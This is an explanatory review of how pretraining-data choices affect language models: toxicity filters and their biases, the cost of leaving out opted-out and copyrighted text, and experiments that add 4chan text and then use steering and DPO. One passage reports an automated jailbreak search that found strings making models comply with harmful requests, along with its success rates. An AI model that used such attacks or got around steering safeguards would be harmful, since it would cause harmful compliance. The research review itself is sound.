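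The 88.5% does not estimate how often filters are wrong on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be harder cases. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, a kappa of only 0.46, and two people cannot represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. Some decisions were difficult. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible, and there were advertisements in both groups.

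### What the filters miss

The filters also leave harmful text in. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. About a third of Llama-Guard's unsafe labels were for private information and another third for intellectual property, neither of which the filters are designed to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters are supposed to cover. Nobody checked all these labels by hand, and the students rejected most of the guardrail labels they saw, so the true number of misses could be much lower.

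Dodge and colleagues pointed out that hateful writing doesn't need words on the blocklist, because people can express contempt through innuendo. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, offer some evidence of how this affects whole corpora. They had GPT-4o sort three million web pages into safe pages, "topical" pages that discuss something harmful, and "toxic" pages that promote it. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of raw Common Crawl but 0.5% of C4. Toxic pages of hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. C4's developers also filtered for quality, which affects all these shares, but a blocklist that worked well against hate should have reduced the share of hateful pages.

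In the same count, topical pages, such as news reports on violence or advice on mental health, made up 3.4% of Common Crawl and 6.8% of C4, which is mildly reassuring about over-removal. Quality filtering had removed so many shopping pages that topical pages took up a larger share of what was left, despite the word list.

Quality filters can't replace toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the quality filter based on OpenWebText kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

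### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

Much of this evidence concerns a crude word list and simple classifiers. A developer could reasonably reply that a model that reads the whole page would distinguish a slur from a report about a slur. Some developers have built filters meant to make such distinctions. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 10,000 expert-labelled examples and meant to remove harmful text without losing facts. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that learns explicit exceptions to its rules so that it wrongly flags minority groups less often.

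By 2025, Mendu and colleagues had trained their own filter, HarmFormer, to reproduce GPT-4o's three-way labels. For toxic pages of all kinds, it had a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%. For hate and violence, precision was 59% and recall 44%, so about two in five of the pages it flagged were not toxic, and it missed more than half of those that were. Most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported hateful acts or statements. GPT-4o made the same mistake when the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts.

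Newer filters do not reliably treat dialects equally either. Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several large language models rated the same sentences as more toxic when they were written in African American English.

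In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran a harder test, using slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. They gave eight language models, four of them built for moderation, 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. Agreement between the models and the community, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for a slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard, a moderation model built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

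Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, had one of the largest gains when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. But it mostly became more lenient, giving lower harm scores to genuine insults as well.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless text and found a similar trade-off across models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did much better, flagging 19% of the harmless items and missing 9% of the harmful ones. Neither Hu nor Chance and Chang tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

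The reply is partly right. Replacing a word list with a good classifier would save many medical and legal pages, and larger models can make fewer mistakes overall. But classifiers small enough to run on the whole web are often trained on a large model's labels, and they repeat any errors it makes about dialect or reclaimed words. Better software also cannot settle cases on which people disagree, such as the sex workers' advertisements.

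A model can score well on standard bias tests while handling a community's language badly, so those tests may not reveal what the model has lost. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of data and found that those with less measured bias against queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. The comparison doesn't show that toxicity filters were the cause. Even a filter that made no mistakes would make models worse at recognising abuse, because they learn to recognise it partly by reading it.

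## Training experiments without opted-out or copyrighted text

In 2025, Fan and colleagues trained models with and without opted-out text. The models trained without it had almost the same general knowledge but did worse in a few narrower areas. Experiments with other kinds of copyrighted text have found larger effects, but most of those experiments changed several things at once.

### The data compliance gap

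Fan and colleagues call a model "compliant" if its training text leaves out the sites that opted out, and "non-compliant" if it includes them. The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between a compliant model and a non-compliant one that are otherwise the same. The gap depends on the test, the model and the amount of training text.

The researchers measured the gap in two ways. First, they pretrained both models from scratch, which is exact but takes a lot of compute. Second, they took a partly trained compliant model and finished its training in several versions, some with opted-out text added. The second method is only an approximation, because the opted-out text arrives late in training, but it takes much less compute and let them add back one subject at a time.

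The models trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters and used 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The compliant version was trained without the 8% of tokens covered by the January 2025 opt-outs. A third model's training data also excluded text from the 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | With opted-out text | Without it | Without news publishers either |
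|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in everyday situations) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande. On the other nine tests, the non-compliant model is slightly ahead, by 41.4 to 41.1. Neither difference means much. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they scored 20–21%, no better than guessing. Tests the models can't do at all can't show whether leaving out data made them worse. ARC-Easy and MMLU are better evidence, and the models scored nearly the same on them.

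### Tables, falsified claims and medicine

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions into types. The compliant model did noticeably worse on two types: facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases, and claims that someone has deliberately altered to fool a language model. An invented example of the second type is changing "the bridge took eight years to build" to "the bridge took eight months to build" and asking whether it is true.

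The researchers suggest that tables and lists are common in scientific and medical documents, whose publishers often opt out, and that training on newspaper articles helps a model reject false claims. They didn't test either explanation. The weakness with altered claims is the more worrying of the two, because when a model accepts a false claim, nothing in its output shows the error. This weakness could also be worse in a model trained on an ordinary web corpus. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a classifier judged educational, whereas opt-outs from a general corpus remove reputable news and leave most misinformation in place.

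The gap in medicine appeared in the second kind of experiment. The researchers picked groups of medical, news, and maths and science sites from the 50 sites that lost the most documents, and added each group back during the last 100 billion tokens of a 1.7-trillion-token run.

| Text in the final stage | PubMedQA (medical research) | Pinocchio: science and health | Pinocchio: facts that change over time |
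|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant text only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 52.8 |
| Plus medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Plus news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 | 54.1 |
| Plus maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 | 51.9 |

Adding the medical sites raised the two relevant scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, PubMedQA fell by 0.4 points and the other score rose by 0.6, so the effect is not very stable. Fan and colleagues reasonably treat the remaining differences as noise, but the news sites raised the score for changing facts by 1.3 points, almost as much as the medical sites raised PubMedQA. The researchers discounted this gain because the news sites did not help on a second test, based on Reuters articles.

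The amount of text may also explain why medicine stood out. The medical sites, which included WebMD, Healthline and the journal publisher BioMed Central, supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the maths and science sites. The experiment can't show whether medicine stood out because medical knowledge is harder to find elsewhere or because there was more medical text.

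### Republished copies replace much of the news

Fan and colleagues searched for 50-token matches with the *New York Times* and found that copies of newspaper articles remain on other websites. They ran the same search for two other sites that had opted out.

| Site | Matching documents before opt-outs | After opt-outs | Share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
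| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

One personal website, for example, had republished a *New York Times* report on a quantum computing laboratory. Medical Xpress mostly republishes university press releases and news agency reports, which also appear elsewhere. Most of the Stack Exchange matches, however, were quotations that both pages had taken from a third source, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", so they don't show that Stack Exchange's own answers survived.

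A model can learn a fact from a copy as easily as from the original. It can also learn the fact from another outlet's account of the same event, which a search for identical passages would miss. This probably explains why the model trained without text from any of the 1,158 news publishers did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about political claims and facts that change over time.

Details that only one newspaper reported should be harder to replace. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. The non-compliant model answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without news publishers 27.3%. They conclude that compliance reduces some specific knowledge. Compliance also made the model slightly less likely to reproduce the newspaper's wording.

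The evidence for lost knowledge is weak, however. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. In the 1.7-trillion-token run, adding news back made no difference (30.1% with it, 30.2% without). Guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the articles, so larger models can do this test, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models knew too little for it to measure what they had lost. The scores also don't measure calibration, so they can't show whether a model that lost a fact became less confident about it.

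### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

Copies help less when the text was never on the open web. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) tested how much this material helps. The culture ministry, which was considering how to compensate authors, had requested the study.

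Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two collections for the same number of steps. The "base" collection had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government documents and other sources. The "extended" collection added books and newspapers controlled by publishers, bringing the total to 82 billion words. Across 28 tasks, the extended model scored 6.73% higher on average. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would rise to about 53.4.

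The researchers then continued training the base model on one type of publisher text at a time. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, however, and the researchers say they still need suitable tests of creative writing and understanding of plots.

These comparisons are less well controlled than those of Fan and colleagues. The extended collection had 42 billion more words than the base collection, but only 26 billion of those were publisher text. The rest included text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the balance between languages. The models trained on one type of text also received 10,000 more training steps than the base model, or about 16% more. No control model received the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gain from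 newspapers may come from training for longer. The ranking of newspapers, nonfiction and fiction is more reliable, because those models all received the same amount of extra training.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Publisher text may matter less once a model has seen enough other text. Mistral may also have already trained on similar material, but its developer hasn't disclosed its data. Fine-tuning on instructions also reduced the benefit.

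The study includes one test area close to values, which combines social bias with resistance to common misconceptions. Of the models trained from scratch, the one trained with publisher text ranked higher. The result for the Mistral-based models is unclear because the study's ranking table lists the base version first, but its text describes the extended version as the leader.

An unplanned experiment came closer to a real opt-out, because some rightsholders saw the results and objected to the use of newspapers in the base collection under existing agreements. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. As in Fan and colleagues' experiment, removing a small part of a large collection had little effect. The large gain came from adding enough text to double the collection, in a language that has far less text than English.

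### Training only on free text

A developer who uses only openly licensed and public-domain text excludes far more data than one who honours opt-outs. *The Common Pile v0.1* tests this approach by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The collections included the web corpus FineWeb and Comma, a filtered and rebalanced version of the Common Pile.

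| Test | Comma | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| Average of seven tests | 40.8 | 43.7 |

The Comma model did as well as the FineWeb model on academic questions but much worse on everyday situations. Its developers note that the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which other research links to good HellaSwag scores. One would expect this gap from a corpus of research papers, official documents and old books. Both models were trained the same way, but Comma's training text was not made by removing copyrighted pages from FineWeb, so the results reflect differences in subject matter and cleaning as well as licensing.

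The developers also trained 7-billion-parameter Comma models. The version trained on a trillion tokens averaged 54.7, ahead of Meta's original LLaMA of the same size at 53.4. That comparison is much looser, because LLaMA dates from 2023 and had a different training recipe. Comma's lead also depends on two programming tests, and LLaMA leads 59.9 to 58.9 without them.

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with longer training. They trained models of four sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from each of nine collections. At every size, the models trained on Comma or the English part of Common Corpus ranked below those trained on any curated collection of mixed or unspecified licence.

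The third freely licensed collection did much better. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combined openly licensed text with government websites and other sources they considered low-risk, and added a large amount of AI-written instruction and reasoning text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture had an average score close to that of a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. But Nezhurina and colleagues found that nearly all of its catching up came from two of the eleven tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where practice with instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 64% and the MixtureVitae model 59%.

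AI-written text also makes it harder to exclude copyrighted material. Nguyen and colleagues took AI-written text only from models with permissive licences, but such a licence covers the model and not necessarily the text it was trained on. The models' output could therefore contain some of what they learned from copyrighted pages. The Common Pile's developers left out AI-written text because the law on this is unsettled. MixtureVitae's developers removed encyclopedia articles on films, sporting events and living people to limit what models memorise about individuals.

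### What Apertus can and can't show

Apertus is the largest test of whether a developer can build a useful model while honouring opt-outs. Its developers trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Applying the January 2025 opt-outs to older crawls removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

*Apertus* reports that its 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5 on tests of general language understanding, about the same as the 67.3 of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model of the same size. On factual knowledge, the Apertus model scored lower, 58.9 to Llama's 66.7. But the smaller Apertus model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama on factual knowledge, 56.9 to 53.2. If opt-outs were the main cause of the larger model's deficit, the smaller one should also have scored below its Llama counterpart, unless only large models can learn the missing facts.

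There are other possible causes. The developers suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate too low, so that it changed too little with each step. They also filtered for toxicity, devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English, and used a training method that discourages verbatim memorisation. They report no matching model trained with the opted-out text, so Apertus can't be used to measure the data compliance gap. It does show that developers can honour opt-outs and still build a competitive open model, at least by the standards of 2025.

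### Larger models and later opt-outs

Fan and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger models, which memorise more and so could lose more when text is left out. Nezhurina and colleagues' results support this: the differences between collections generally grew with model size, and MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom at the smallest size but in the middle at the largest. Equal performance between two small models is therefore weak evidence that larger models would also perform equally.

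Longer training may instead narrow the gap. Fan and colleagues found a smaller gap on Pinocchio after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion, perhaps because a larger amount of training text includes more copies and alternative accounts of what was left out. But their compliant collection still held 4.5 trillion tokens, so they never ran short of new text. The experiments don't test what happens when a developer already uses nearly all the good text available and has to replace what it lost with repeated or poorer text.

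The effect of further opt-outs is also unlikely to grow linearly. Suppose five unrelated sites each carry a certain fact, and each has a 10% chance of opting out. The chance that all five opt out is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If each site's chance rises to 60%, the chance of losing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In practice the loss could come sooner, because sites in the same field often opt out together. A gap near zero in January 2025 could therefore still be followed by a substantial one.

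Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 opt-outs. A repeat would need a new way to identify them. Fan and colleagues looked for sites that block particular crawlers, but many sites now use Content Signals, lines in robots.txt that state which uses the owner allows. Lawenda found that these were the main form of refusal for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones in October 2026, so the older method would miss most of these opt-outs.

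Some developers already exclude more than opt-outs require. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a filter that drops the entire domains of news outlets, magazines, book publishers and academic publishers, along with pages with copyright notices. Judging by Fan and colleagues' results, losing academic publishers may harm a model more than losing news outlets, because other sites repeat the news more readily than the tables and findings of medical research.

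## Training experiments with and without toxic text

Removing toxic text from pretraining could make a model less abusive but worse at moderating abuse written by people. Researchers measured this trade-off in 2023 by filtering web text at different strengths. In 2025, another group added posts from an abusive forum to clean web text and found that some of the resulting models were easier to correct after pretraining.

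### Producing abuse and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with the classifier Perspective API instead of filtering with C4's usual word list. Each version dropped the documents above a certain score, except for one "inverse" version that dropped the least toxic documents. The table shows how each filter changed the average score on a large set of question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

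| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The model trained with the least toxic documents removed did best on every recognition test. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text before these tests, but this did not make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining.

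Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have done worse at answering questions only because they had less training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2 points, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0. The toxicity filter also removes some good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and better written than the rest, partly because books contain a lot of swearing and sex. In a similar experiment with the Pile, a corpus with labelled sources, the researchers left out books, about 7% of the text. Toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%.

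The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They also used Perspective API both to filter the training text and to score the models' output, which probably makes filtering look more effective than it would to a human reader. They nevertheless recommended that developers prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. That advice is only good if later training works at least as well on a model that has learned from toxic text as on one that has not, and they did not test this.

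### Adding 4chan to clean web text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to pretraining data. They pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web dataset, mixed with varying amounts of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive discussion. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Every model received the same amount of C4, so the 4chan posts did not replace any of it. The researchers trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

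The added posts barely changed the models' general abilities. Average accuracy on eight standard tests stayed at 51–52%. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had little of the knowledge MMLU tests. The models got steadily better at classifying text as toxic or harmless as the amount of 4chan text increased.

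The base models also became more toxic. The researchers prompted them with two datasets and used Perspective API to score the continuations from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful passages, many about minority groups, while RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings. With 10% 4chan text, the average score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

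The researchers then post-trained the models using two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Lower scores in the table mean less toxic output.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
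|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was much less toxic than the one trained only on C4, even though it had started out more toxic. The pattern was the same after supervised fine-tuning, but the gain on ToxiGen was less than two points.

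The DPO result is striking partly because DPO lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only slightly, from 41.4 to 38.9. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked answers that was not designed to reduce abuse. A developer who wanted a less toxic model would normally include preferences about toxicity. Doing so might help the clean model more and narrow the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

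### Steering the model as it writes

Li and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes but leaves its parameters unchanged. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can record them for toxic and harmless passages and find a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, along which the two groups differ. If toxic passages average 6 along that direction and harmless ones average 2, subtracting 4 along it each time the model produces a token should make its writing more like the harmless passages.

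The researchers steered the model at 30 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier words. They picked the heads whose activations best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and tried three steering strengths.

Steering can also damage ordinary writing, so the researchers measured each model's prediction loss on general web text. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens (e^2.60 ≈ 13), and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to about 25 tokens.

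| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

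The results favor including 4chan most clearly under weak steering, which raised the loss by 0.03 in both models but lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 4chan model and only 5 points in the clean one. Stronger steering is harder to judge because the same setting raised the loss more in the 4chan model. A fairer comparison uses settings with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The advantage of including 4chan therefore depends on the test and on how much additional loss a developer will accept.

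Even a written instruction to be respectful worked better on the 4chan model. It lowered that model's ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 29.1 and the clean model's from 41.4 to 32.1, while barely changing either model's loss.

The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded against both models about 80% of the time. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

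All of these benefits depend on keeping steering on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it only on clean text.

### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A model usually has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If a concept is rare in the training text, the model gains little from keeping its direction separate from the others. Toxicity might then share much of its direction with, say, medical vocabulary. A toxicity classifier would make mistakes on medical text, and steering away from toxicity would also disturb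 the model's medical writing. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity a more separate direction, making it easier to detect and to adjust without affecting other concepts.

To make this precise, the researchers define the *entanglement* of a concept as its overlap with whichever other concept it overlaps most:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept i, and the dot product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because arrows pointing in opposite directions also interfere. Pushing the model along one moves it backwards along the other.

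If the lines for three concepts are evenly spaced in a two-dimensional plane, 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the two close concepts have an entanglement of 0.94. The third has an entanglement of only 0.17 and can be adjusted almost independently, so crowding the other two together has made it easier to control.

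A result in geometry called the Welch bound limits how far crowding can be avoided. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three concepts in two dimensions, this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, which the even arrangement achieves. For 12 concepts in four dimensions, it gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. No arrangement of 12 lines in four dimensions is spaced evenly enough to reach that limit, and the best possible value is 0.5.

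Li and colleagues used those numbers in a toy experiment. They trained tiny networks with four-dimensional activations on three repeating patterns of the same four symbols, such as A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. Each pattern has four possible starting points, so the network has 12 features to represent. The researchers made one pattern rarer than the others and trained ten networks at each level of rarity. Features of the common patterns had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare pattern were more entangled, but the difference shrank as that pattern became more common.

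### Evidence for the explanation in the larger models

The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each attention head's activations in their billion-parameter models to see how well it could separate toxic from harmless text. They used probes instead of measuring the entanglement of toxicity because nobody knows how many concepts a model of that size represents. Average accuracy was roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads where the probe was especially accurate, which matters more for steering.

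This supports the idea that the 4chan model represents toxicity more clearly, but it does not show that reduced overlap with other concepts is the reason. The comparison also used the 25% model, although steering worked best at 10%. If a clearer representation were all that mattered, steering should have kept improving as the 4chan share increased.

In a second test, the researchers found the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. But the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay", so both directions may partly track which group a text mentions, and not only whether the text is abusive. Xu and colleagues described the same mistake in toxicity classifiers, and a model that makes it could still score well at recognising hate speech.

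The geometry also gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be as large in bigger models. The paper's models have 1,024-dimensional activations. Even with a million concepts, the Welch bound is only about 0.03 at that width and about 0.01 at 8,192 dimensions. Real models can be much more crowded than the bound requires, as the toy networks were. But a wider model has more room to keep even a rare concept separate, so it may need fewer examples of it.

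### How far the 4chan result goes

One experiment with small models and an extreme forum can't settle whether developers should filter toxic text, though Li and colleagues present their work as a definitive answer. Their best results came from a corpus that was about 10% 4chan text. By Mendu and colleagues' count, pages promoting hate or violence made up only 0.2% of raw Common Crawl, so a developer who merely stopped filtering would fall far short of 10% and would have to add abusive text deliberately to reach it. Adding 5% 4chan text gave a good part of the DPO benefit, but Li and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 5%, the range that matters most for ordinary web text.

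4chan posts are also more alike than the text toxicity filters usually remove. Posts on one political board share a style and a set of targets, so a model might easily learn to treat them as a distinct kind of text. A filter applied to the whole web removes pornography, violent fiction, insults and harmless writing about minorities.

The benefit also shrank when the share of 4chan text passed a certain point. With steering, output was least toxic at 10% 4chan text and grew more toxic beyond that, though it was still less toxic than the clean model's. With DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. The entanglement explanation doesn't predict this reversal. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best amount by experiment.

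Automatic scoring adds more uncertainty because toxicity classifiers make errors, and Perspective API may also give low scores to text that makes no sense. Prediction loss rose sharply under strong steering, so some of the very low toxicity scores there could reflect garbled writing.

### Experiments that favour removing toxic text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that filtering reduced toxic output, although they describe its effectiveness as limited. They trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, replacing the filtered text with clean text to keep the amount of training the same. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The table shows the results for their 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The second classifier in the table specialises in implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping.

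| Method | Prompts with toxic output | The same, by the second classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| DPO, without filtering | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

In the first column, filtering with a classifier reduced toxic output more than DPO did, but the researchers used the same classifier to filter the data and to measure the result. By the second classifier's scores, filtering and DPO were about equal. Filtering had almost no effect on perplexity. The researchers did not apply DPO to the filtered models, so their results don't show whether filtering makes later correction harder, as Li and colleagues would predict. They also didn't test recognition.

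The penalty in the last row is Coalson and colleagues' own method. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and then trains the model to make those tokens less likely. The method greatly reduced toxicity but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

It also tracked how probable toxic words were at each layer of the models. In the unfiltered model, they began to grow more probable about halfway through the layers. DPO left most of this process intact and only slightly reduced their probability in the last three layers, from 0.16 to 0.13. In the penalised model, toxic words stayed improbable at every layer. The DPO result supports a premise of the 4chan experiment, that post-training tends to suppress toxic behaviour without removing what produces it.

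Coalson and colleagues' steering test suggests that the penalised model still has toxic representations, although they conclude that it lacks them. When they pushed the model's activations backwards along its toxicity direction, it produced toxic text for every prompt. The model evidently still distinguished toxic from harmless text and had learned to avoid producing it. The penalty requires toxic text in the training data, so its success is not an argument for removing that text.

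Filtering may have a clearer benefit for social bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a limited corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences instead harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less. This suggests that the toxic text caused some of the bias, while the loss of performance came from having less text. Longpre and colleagues did not run a similar control for their question-answering results.

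### Larger models and text about harm

No one appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a much larger model, but two studies from 2026 are relevant. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as in the 4chan experiment. They trained one model only on pages judged safe. For others, they added example refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the dangers, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. In one of two setups, they also flagged harmful text with a special marker.

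With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful prompts. Sam and colleagues say this complements Li and colleagues' findings. The result suggests that removing everything about harm can backfire. But the other models were also trained on explanations of the dangers and examples of refusals, so the result is not evidence that a model needs to be trained on raw abuse. In the setup without markers, introducing the rewritten material earlier made it slightly easier for a probe to separate safe from unsafe web pages. A model may therefore be able to learn what harm looks like from text that describes and explains it.

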